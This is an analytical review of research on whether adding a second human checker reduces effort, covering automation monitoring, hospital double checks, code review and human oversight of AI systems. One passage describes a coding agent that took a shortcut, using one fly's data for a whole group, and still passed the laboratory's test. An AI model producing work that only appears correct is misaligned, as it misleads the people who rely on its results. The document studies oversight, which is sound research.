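Together, a pair checked about 13 more trials than one person working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The researchers concluded that the second person had not improved overall reliability and suggested that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of redundancy.

This conclusion is too strong. The confidence interval runs from pairs checking about 6 fewer trials than people working alone to pairs checking 31 more. People working alone left about 32 trials unchecked, so the data are compatible both with no benefit from a second person and with a benefit that covers almost all the unchecked trials. If the true advantage were as large as the one observed, an experiment with 18 people in each group would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

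The true uncertainty is probably greater still, because the researchers seem to have counted each pair's score twice, which makes the sample look larger than it was. The two members of a pair share one team score, but the published test has as many degrees of freedom as it would if all 36 participants had supplied separate scores.

On average, pairs did better than lone monitors. A lone monitor checked 78% of trials. Each member of a pair had to check only about 53% for the pair to do better, and they checked 59%. Pairs left an average of 19 trials unchecked, about 40% fewer than one person did. If the figures are accurate, that is a useful improvement, although it requires a second operator's time.

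The pairs' advantage may not last, however. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and members of pairs slightly less. The pairs' lead was clear for about the first eight minutes and then nearly vanished, except in one later four-minute block. An operator's shift lasts much longer than the 48-minute session, so the trend would matter more than the average if it continued, but one session is not enough to tell whether it would.

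#### Loafing or reasonable priorities

Members of pairs may have used the time they saved for the two tasks that nobody else would do for them. Dividing their attention this way would be sensible and might even benefit a plant. The researchers recorded performance on those tasks but did not report it in the article, so readers can't tell whether people worked less or only worked on something else.

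Felt responsibility does little to explain the drop. Members of pairs agreed much less than people working alone that they were "solely responsible" for monitoring, but this only confirms that they understood the instructions. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how liable they felt or how motivated they were, though with four-point scales and so few people, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

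The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked it but not whether they would catch a failure. Someone who checks can still miss an error, for example by clicking on two readings out of habit without comparing them to the diagnosis.

Earlier experiments did include automation failures. In two studies from the same research group, published in 2007 and 2013, people who thought they had a partner checked the automation less and were more likely to overlook a failure. Participants working alone checked nearly everything, which left no room for a pair to do better. Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person teams with individuals on errors of omission, where people fail to respond to a problem that the automation has missed, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation. Cymek and colleagues report that teams made about as many errors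 of both kinds as individuals. Skitka and colleagues did not measure how much each person monitored, so team members may have loafed, or may have checked diligently and made the same mistakes.

### Expecting individual feedback

If people loaf because nobody can tell who did the work, recording each person's performance should make them loaf less. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested this in two experiments with similar tasks. Some participants worked alone and others with a partner. Some of those with a partner were told that only the team's performance would be evaluated, while the rest expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment.

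Team members who expected only a team evaluation checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two members found no more failures than one person. But members who expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and together they had an advantage over one person.

The 25% loss is close to the limit in the earlier table. If two people miss failures independently, a loss of that size cancels the benefit of a second person only when someone working alone catches at least 89% of the failures. If a lone monitor catches 60%, two people who each catch 45% would together catch about 70%. So a second monitor can still help when people loaf by a quarter, and Cymek's result applies most directly to tasks that one diligent person can already do well.

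The experiments give good reason to think that accountability matters, because both groups with partners shared the same task with the same number of people. Feedback came only after the session, so it couldn't have taught anyone to monitor better, and expecting it was enough to improve monitoring. Still, a student who expects one report from a researcher may respond differently from an employee who has received the same monthly report for years. Cymek's result also doesn't show whether expecting feedback made people feel more responsible or only made them want to avoid a bad score.

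### Checking after somebody else

In the chemical plant, both people monitored the system at the same time. At work, the second check often comes after the first, and the second person may see what the first one decided. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022 with people who inspected the quality of chemical products. When the first inspector made almost no errors, the second inspectors checked less and less over time, so they missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

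The second person learned from experience that checking rarely changed anything. If the first inspector misses 1 defect in 50 and 1 product in 20 is defective, the second will find a defect in about 1 product in 1,000. Someone who stops checking after several hundred good products is responding to real evidence about a colleague, but the only reason for the second inspection is to catch the occasional missed defect.

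#### A robot as the first inspector

The 2023 experiment by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch replaced the first inspector with an industrial robot arm called Panda. Participants searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they searched.

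Some participants inspected the boards alone. Others received boards on which the robot appeared to have already marked the defects in red, though its inspection was staged. The 320 images were split into four blocks with 24 defects each. The robot's marks were perfect in the first three blocks but missed five defects in the last.

People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups nevertheless uncovered around 90% of the boards and spent about the same time on them, getting faster as they practised. They also gave similar ratings of how hard they had worked and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who trusted the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

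If so, an organisation would have to know how many errors reviewers catch to detect the problem. Recording how long they spend on a case or which pages they open wouldn't reveal it. The experiment is another example of people performing worse without saying that they feel less responsible.

The evidence for the drop is modest, though. The analysis covered 42 people, and the result depends on five defects. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and the published test statistic gives about 0.07 for a two-sided test. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Participants signed up for a study of either "human–robot collaboration" or "visual inspection", and people who choose a study about robots may be more inclined to trust them.

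It is also unclear whether social loafing caused the lower performance. People may rely too much on any aid that has been right hundreds of times, whether or not they see it as a teammate. Bright red marks could also draw attention to the defects already found and away from the rest of the board. A comparison with identical marks from a program that isn't described as a partner could help separate these explanations.

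Inspection still worked much better with the robot. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and people found an average of 3.3 of the other five, for a total of about 98%, assuming they left its correct marks in place. People working alone found around 80%. Because of loafing, the team missed roughly one more defect out of 96, which might matter a great deal if the board controls an aircraft. But this robot with an inattentive inspector is a better choice than an inspector alone.

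### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it to a patient. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses almost always did some kind of check, but the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the dose should be.

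Where the rules required a double check, the check had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the checks may have prevented some errors or none. This result mainly concerns checks in which the second nurse already knew the expected answer. Only 36 checks were independent, too few for the researchers to estimate how well independent checks work.

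When the rules did not require a second check, nurses asked for one in about a quarter of cases, and errors were less common in those cases (odds ratio 0.71). A nurse who asks for help because a calculation looks wrong may get a more careful check than one who is following a routine. Alternatively, careful nurses may ask more often and make fewer mistakes anyway. The checks weren't assigned at random, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average, time that nurses could have spent on other patients.

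Breast cancer screening is a more encouraging example. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second finds some cancers that the first missed. Both search the same image, but they can work separately and record their conclusions before discussing the case. A nurse who hears the expected dose before checking the label has much less opportunity to disagree.

A second reader can also add false alarms. If each of two radiologists wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, and either can call a woman back for more tests, they may together call back nearly 10%. Many programmes therefore use discussion or a third reader to settle disagreements, which reduces false alarms but can lead to a cancer being dismissed when only one reader saw it. The experiments with automation counted checks or missed failures, so they provide little evidence about false alarms.

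### Naming a code reviewer

Software companies usually have at least one programmer review another's changes before they take effect. The author can ask a particular colleague or a whole team, where any member can take the request. A team request resembles the volunteer's dilemma because everyone wants the review done, but each person has other work.

Engineers at Meta suspected that the bystander effect was slowing down code reviews requested from a whole team. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a randomised trial with about 12,500 code authors. Before the trial, no single person was responsible for a team request, as Rigby et al. (2025) explain in the journal version. In one arm of the trial, when an author had asked only a team, the software also assigned the review to one of the three most suitable reviewers, chosen at random. Naming someone reduced the time in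 review by 11.6%.

This trial is some of the best evidence that a named owner matters at work, because real employees doing their usual jobs were randomly assigned to each version. Reviews were faster, but the trial doesn't show that the named reviewers caught more defects, and a reviewer under pressure to respond could catch fewer. The software also chose people who were likely to be suitable, so part of the gain may have come from finding the right person quickly.

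#### Group requests at Mozilla

Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026), in *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, looked at quality as well as speed. They analysed about 66,000 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser and recorded which ones later caused a regression, a fault in something that used to work. A third of the changes had gone only to a group for review, and almost two thirds only to named individuals.

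Group requests led to fewer regressions than individual ones, with an odds ratio of 0.70 after adjusting for the size of the change, the type of task and other factors. About a quarter of all changes caused a regression, so this corresponds to roughly 21% for group requests and 28% for individual ones. If spreading responsibility over a group made reviewers careless, group requests should have led to more regressions. Approval took about as long either way.

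Group and individual requests both averaged 1.16 completed reviews, so one person usually did the work in either case. The code's author picks the reviewer for an individual request, but members of a group decide among themselves who should respond, and they may know better who understands the code. Some teams delete the group request once a member has taken it, so that this person is responsible for the review and nobody else spends time on it.

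The Mozilla results are observational, and code authors may send different kinds of changes to groups. Kucera and colleagues checked several possible explanations, such as the code author's experience and the amount of discussion, and none accounted for the difference. Differences between teams that often use group requests and teams that rarely do may still explain part of the result. The study doesn't prove that group requests improve quality, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they generally make reviewers careless.

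Meta's result may differ from Mozilla's because the two companies handled requests that nobody wanted to review differently. At Mozilla, automatic rules send some changes to a group, and most of those requests block the change until somebody approves it, so its author has a strong reason to find a reviewer if nobody volunteers. The researchers at Meta studied the effect of naming a particular person as reviewer, while those at Mozilla compared groups that may already have had good ways of finding one.

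#### An extra reviewer for risky code

Meta has also tested a genuine second check. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026), in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, studied more than 15,000 code changes that a language model had rated among the riskiest 5%. For a random selection of them, the software assigned an extra, named reviewer and warned the author if they tried to proceed without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason.

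The new process led to more comments and more revisions. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviews took only 0.45% longer. The extra reviewer seems to have been worthwhile, at least when the organisation reserved the second check for the few cases that seemed to need it. People are less likely to treat a check as pointless if someone tells them why the case is unusual.

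But the trial can't separate the effect of the extra reviewer from that of the warning, which may have prompted authors to improve their own code. It also measured success mainly by the language model's risk score, not by the number of faults that reached users. Paraspatki and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing the extra reviewer for over 5,000 risky changes. Reviewers chosen for their recent experience with the code and its author wrote 9.94% more comments and approved 7.77% more changes. The additional comments suggest greater involvement, but the additional approvals could mean better code or more lenient reviewers.

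### Making the second check count

Independence, individual results and a named owner solve different problems. Naming an owner makes it more likely that someone will do the check, but it doesn't make a second check more careful. If one of the two reviewers at the stadium becomes the official owner of a match, the other may take this as permission to relax. Each reviewer needs a separate duty to examine the photographs if the match is to have two real checks.

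Two reviewers can stay independent if the software hides the first reviewer's decision until the second has recorded one. This prevents the second from copying the first, but both may still relax because they know another check exists. Cymek's experiments suggest that individual feedback can help counter this relaxation, provided someone can tell who performed well.

It is difficult to measure what share of errors a reviewer catches when errors are rare. Suppose that 1 match in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer examines 100 matches a day. A supervisor would see about one wrong match every ten days, and would need around 36 of them, or about a year's worth, to tell with reasonable confidence that the reviewer catches 60% of errors and not 80%. Adding known errors to the reviewer's work could provide the same information within weeks, and would also give the reviewer more errors to find.

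## Experiments on people who oversee AI

The machines in most monitoring experiments had one narrow job, such as controlling a reaction chamber or marking defects on circuit boards. AI systems now do much more varied work, and an overseer may have to judge both the result and how the system reached it.

### What overseers do

Some overseers confirm or reject one output at a time, like the two reviewers at the stadium. Others handle cases that software has flagged as doubtful, such as unusual loan applications. A newer job is supervising AI agents, which take a goal from a user, plan the steps and carry them out with other software. An agent may ask permission before it deletes a file, and the overseer decides whether to allow it. Gaube and colleagues point out that intervening can also mean halting a whole process, escalating a decision or redesigning the system. According to *Design Considerations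 for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, describes how a computational biology laboratory evaluates coding agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The researchers discovered the problem only when they went through the agent's steps.

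An overseer who saw only the answer would have had no reason to reject it. But reading through the steps can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

The laboratory's researchers decide the task and instructions in advance, run the agent, then examine its output and records, rather than watching it continuously. They also discuss how much of the method the instructions should spell out. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that very detailed instructions would give away the solution and make the agent look more capable than it was.

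Oversight is spread over several people and stages. The company that builds an agent decides what records it keeps, the organisation that uses it decides who may stop it, and the user checks its work. Passi and Singh argue that builders and organisations should take more of the responsibility, because users without enough time, information or authority may be blamed for failures they could not have prevented. This arrangement differs from having several people do the same check, because good records from the builder cannot replace a careful check by the user. But each party still has someone else to rely on. The fieldwork did not measure whether this makes people relax, and people in a laboratory that studies agents' mistakes are probably more watchful than those in an ordinary office.

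### How the work differs from laboratory tasks

| Feature | An overseer's work | The experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Rare and often hard to recognise | One obvious emergency, or a few planted errors |
| Sharing | Several people may take cases from one queue | Everyone faces the same emergency or monitors the same machine |
| Procedure | Rules often set out what to check and whom to tell | Bystanders have no rules, while people under orders have almost no choice |
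| Victim | Usually out of sight | Often within sight or hearing |
| Repetition | Many similar cases over months or years | One decision, or a session of an hour or two |
| Personal consequences | Possible discipline, dismissal or legal liability | Few or none after the session |

An overseer usually has to notice a problem before deciding whether to act, whereas someone who hears a seizure already knows that something is wrong. The bystander experiments therefore can't show how well people notice problems. The monitoring experiments may overestimate this ability, because a planted error every few minutes helps to keep people alert.

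A shared queue is like a review request sent to a whole team of programmers. Each reviewer may leave a difficult case for somebody else, which delays it. But once a reviewer has taken a case, they may be the only person who looks at it. Sharing a queue could therefore make reviewers slower to take cases without making them less careful.

Fixed procedures should reduce pluralistic ignorance, since a reviewer with a clear rule doesn't need to look at colleagues to decide whether something is wrong. They may also allow displacement of responsibility, since a reviewer who approves a wrong match after completing a checklist can blame the people who wrote the checklist.

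Reviewers may know the person harmed by a wrong match only as a name on a screen. If Bandura was right that a sense of responsibility does little to restrain people who can't see the harm they cause, making reviewers feel more responsible might not make them much more careful.

Repeated work teaches overseers how seldom the system fails, and it may also weaken the skill they need when it does. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who reviews contracts drafted by AI for two years and no longer writes any. The article is an opinion piece and did not test overseers, but the concern is reasonable. If the lawyer misses an omission, the cause may be lack of practice rather than not feeling responsible.

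Participants in most of the experiments faced nothing close to liability. A doctor who could lose her licence has a strong reason to check an AI's diagnosis. She also has a reason to choose whatever would be easiest to defend later, which may mean following the AI even when she has doubts. The hospital and code-review studies involved professionals with real duties, but did not vary how much liability they faced.

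### When the software leaves only one option

An overseer may officially make the decision even when the software leaves almost nothing to decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects felt responsibility in a preregistered experiment with 274 people. Participants supervised a simulated delivery drone in ten short flights. On each flight, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

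An AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four or two actions, or had only one available. The correct action was always available in the first nine flights. On the last flight, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

People with only one action to choose felt much less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another. The number of options accounted for about 35% of the variation in ratings, according to a calculation from the published test. Having a real choice seems to have mattered much more than having many options. This fits the experiments on orders, where ratings of responsibility fell by more than half when people had no choice.

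Participants with one option could reject it, but they did so in only about 3% of their decisions. Faas and colleagues call rejection a "pseudo-choice", because doing nothing could not save the drone. In many other jobs, rejection would be a real choice. A reviewer who rejects a face match, for example, prevents any action based on it.

The low ratings may have been accurate. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, and people with one option could see that they had little influence. People with several options could easily have believed that another action would have worked, so they may have felt responsible for something outside their control.

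The abstract states that judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the results section reports a small difference between people with one option and people with six, which accounted for about 3% of the variation. Judgements of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly. Participants therefore do not seem to have shifted most of the responsibility they stopped feeling onto the AI or its developer.

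Restricting people to one action also made their decisions more accurate, while restricting them to two or four did not. This shows that giving people a choice makes their decisions less accurate when the AI is right, as it was in the first nine flights. We can infer little from this about real systems that sometimes hide the correct option. An overseer who can only approve or reject what such a system offers may recognise the mistake but be unable to correct it.

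### Advice that overseers can ignore

Most AI advice leaves people free to choose any option. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) studied how such advice affects military decisions. In their pilot experiment, 31 Belgian officer cadets acted as drone operators on a simulated battlefield.

When an enemy appeared, a cadet could attack, which would kill the enemy but might also kill nearby allies, or hold fire, in which case five allies would die. For example, if an attack had a 30% chance of killing 20 allies, the expected loss was six lives, so holding fire was slightly better. Each cadet made these decisions with three levels of support. The basic display marked the area around the enemy where allies were at risk. The next level added a scale showing the size of the risk, and the highest level added a recommendation on whether to attack.

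The cadets rated their responsibility after each part on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Both kinds of support lowered the ratings significantly compared with the basic display. Even 59 is well above the middle of the scale, so most cadets probably still felt largely responsible.

Their decisions changed much less. They chose the option with the lowest expected loss 94% of the time with the basic display, 93% with the risk scale and 96% with the recommendation. AI support had no significant effect on temporal binding.

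A drop in felt responsibility doesn't have to make decisions worse, at least when the advice is good. The pilot's recommendations always followed the expected losses, so it could not show whether cadets would catch a bad one. *Split-Second Decisions* reports a later experiment in which cadets and officers sometimes received obviously wrong suggestions. They were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI suggested it, and they felt less responsible when working with the AI. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong suggestions more often. They also seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong, so the drop may depend on how people judge the advice, not just on whether they receive it.

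However, people can follow poor advice without handing over responsibility. In two preregistered experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants classified ambiguous images as showing enemies or civilians. An artificial agent then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They strongly tended to trust the agent too much, and their confidence depended on whether it agreed with them. They may simply have believed, mistakenly, that the agent could see something they had missed.

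A human adviser can have the same kind of influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) followed 62 US military cadets who worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. Many of the cadets who changed a moral choice after one recommendation changed it again after the opposite one. They cited both trust in the adviser and their own values as reasons for their choices. An experiment on AI advice therefore needs a comparison with human advice to show that people respond differently because the adviser is a machine.

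### Telling doctors who is responsible

Organisations can state who will answer for a mistake, even though they can't control how responsible an overseer feels. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether such statements affect doctors' decisions. They randomly assigned physicians in China to four groups and analysed the results of 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group.

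Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from medical licensing exam questions. After making an initial diagnosis, the physician saw a diagnosis and explanation from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own. The control group received no message about responsibility. A second group was told that physicians bore full responsibility, and a third that physicians shared it equally with the AI's developers. The fourth group received reminders of responsibility when its physicians disagreed with the AI.

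| Message about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | – | – |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | +0.4 | −8.9 to +9.8 |
| Shared equally with developers | 49.6% | −9.6 | −19.9 to +0.7 |
| Reminder during disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 | +4.3 to +20.7 |

The effect of shared responsibility was in the direction that diffusion of responsibility would predict, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference, perhaps because they already assumed this.

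The improvement with reminders is better supported (p = 0.004). But a message that appears during a disagreement also gives people a reason to think again. A reminder to recheck the symptoms, with no mention of responsibility, might have worked just as well, but Liu and Wu did not test one. All three groups with messages also saw a statement before the first case and a prompt during each case, so the wording may have mattered as well as the timing.

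#### Why diffusion may not explain the result

Liu and Wu did not measure felt responsibility, and they describe diffusion only as a plausible explanation. Diffusion does not easily explain some of their other results. Physicians in the shared-responsibility and reminder groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, and the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure. Both also gave themselves less credit for the diagnoses and found the work less demanding, yet one group had the lowest accuracy and the other the highest.

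The groups began with similar accuracy, so the final gap must have come largely from which diagnoses they changed. The physicians who received reminders corrected wrong diagnoses more often, or abandoned right ones less often. Their success shows that accepting more advice and claiming less credit do not necessarily lead to worse decisions, though careless acceptance of the AI's advice could explain the poor result in the shared-responsibility group.

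Physicians who shared responsibility were also more overconfident. Liu and Wu measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.38 when responsibility was shared, 0.15 in the control group and 0.04 in the reminder group. These figures probably compare average confidence with average accuracy, although the article describes a comparison for each diagnosis. A gap of 0.04 would be implausibly low for that comparison, because physicians who got 28% of the cases wrong would have had to be almost certain each time that they were wrong.

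The equal group sizes are also puzzling. According to the article, the platform used simple randomisation, which assigns each person independently. With 96 people, this would produce four groups of exactly 24 only about once in 900 attempts. The platform may have balanced the groups or replaced people who failed the attention checks. This doesn't invalidate the trial, but it is a reason to want a clearer account of the procedure.

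The physicians had no patient in front of them and no real liability, regardless of the message they received, so the experiment shows the effect of a statement about responsibility more than the effect of responsibility itself. The trial is still unusually relevant because licensed professionals made decisions with a recent AI system. A larger replication that also measured felt responsibility would be valuable.

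### Responsibility in a team with an AI

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue that working with an AI can make people feel more responsible, although the reverse might be expected. In four experiments with a total of 1,801 people, participants read about a bank team, either two people or a person and an AI, that had made a mistake with loans. The story did not identify which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two members with a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher score meant more responsibility for the human employee they were judging.

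| Mistake | Person judged | Average with a human partner | Average with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending, first study | Participant | 41 | 48 |
| False financial information | Another employee | 51 | 65 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 54 | 65 |
| Loans that clients could not afford | Participant | 48 | 59 |
| Discriminatory lending, fourth study | Another employee | 55 | 64 |
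| Discriminatory lending, fourth study | Participant | 45 | 56 |

Participants assigned more responsibility to the human with an AI partner in every comparison. They did this even when judging themselves, which goes against the idea that people will always use an AI as an excuse. Results were similar for a serious mistake and a minor filing error.

Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people see an AI as less free to make its own decisions. In the second study, participants thought the human employee had more autonomy when the partner was an AI, and those who saw a larger difference tended to hold the employee more responsible. But they rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so someone who had just blamed the employee may have described the employee as free to choose to justify that judgement.

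Participants also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Most scores were fairly close to the middle when both team members were human, but they varied much more when one was an AI. In the second study, if the scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of people held the AI more responsible than the human.

#### A larger share of less responsibility

These results don't contradict the finding that AI support lowers felt responsibility, because the slider measures only each member's share. Suppose an employee working with a colleague would rate both her own responsibility and the colleague's at 60 out of 100, a 50% share for her. With an AI partner, she might rate her own at 50 and the AI's at 30. Her share would rise to about 63%, although she felt less responsible than with the colleague.

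Nyilasy and colleagues also compared an AI partner with a human one, while Salatino and colleagues compared different levels of AI support. People could feel most responsible when working alone, less so with an AI and least so with another person. The experiment with Bobby, the virtual partner, would fit this pattern, since people felt slightly less in control with it than alone. None of the loan studies included people working alone.

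The participants only imagined the team, and the researchers did not preregister the studies. Half of the comparisons concern another employee, so they show how observers assign blame rather than how responsible that employee would feel. Both matter for an overseer, who may put less effort into a check because she feels that the AI shares the work, then find that others hold her responsible when the check fails.

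*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* provides evidence that people sometimes use an AI to avoid responsibility. In a dictator game, people could involve an AI in deciding how much money to give someone else. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and people who considered the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Prosocial people, who tend to care about others, were also more likely to involve it, which makes it less plausible that those who used the AI gave less because they were more selfish to begin with. Unlike the bank employees, the participants chose whether to involve the AI and could gain money by sharing responsibility.

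### Several people overseeing the same AI

The stadium example is based on Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, which requires two people to verify a match separately. The rule doesn't apply yet because the EU has postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Because both people have to confirm a match, the rule helps prevent false matches but also rejects more true ones, much as a second radiologist can add false alarms. This may be worthwhile when a false match could lead to someone being turned away or questioned, but an organisation that measures only how many false matches get through won't notice the additional true matches it rejects.

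The requirement to verify "separately" addresses one weakness of double checks, which is that a second reviewer who only endorses the first adds very little. But two confirmations in a log don't prove that two people examined the photographs. Even if they did, both may have seen the same confidence score from the system, and the experiments with random and wrong advice suggest that such a score could mislead them both.

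None of the experiments in this section had several people separately overseeing the same AI system. This is the main gap in the evidence. In the closest experiments, pairs monitored simpler automation, and each person checked about a quarter less than someone working alone. Those experiments did not involve an AI that could explain its answers, argue for them or carry out a long series of actions.

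Other research comes close to testing whether human overseers relax when they have a colleague. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) cites an experiment that compared groups with individuals who used AI advice to judge whether defendants would reoffend. However, a group that discusses a case and gives one answer is different from two people who each have to confirm it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studied the reverse arrangement, in which one person received advice from one, three or five AIs. In a task about income, people with three advisers were about 3 percentage points more accurate than people with one, but they also reported less autonomy. One person still made the decision, so this result can't show how having a human colleague affects overseers.

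*Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) refers to earlier calls for research on whole teams, not just one person supervising one system. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to work alone or in pairs with the same AI, add known errors to their cases, and record which errors they caught and how responsible they felt. Some pairs could share a queue, while in other pairs both reviewers would examine every case.

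Such a test would have to be large. In the stadium example, a lone reviewer caught 80% of wrong matches and a pair who had relaxed caught 84%. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 1,400 planted errors in each condition, for example, 20 errors for each of about 72 lone reviewers and 72 pairs. It would need even more errors if reviewers differed widely in skill.
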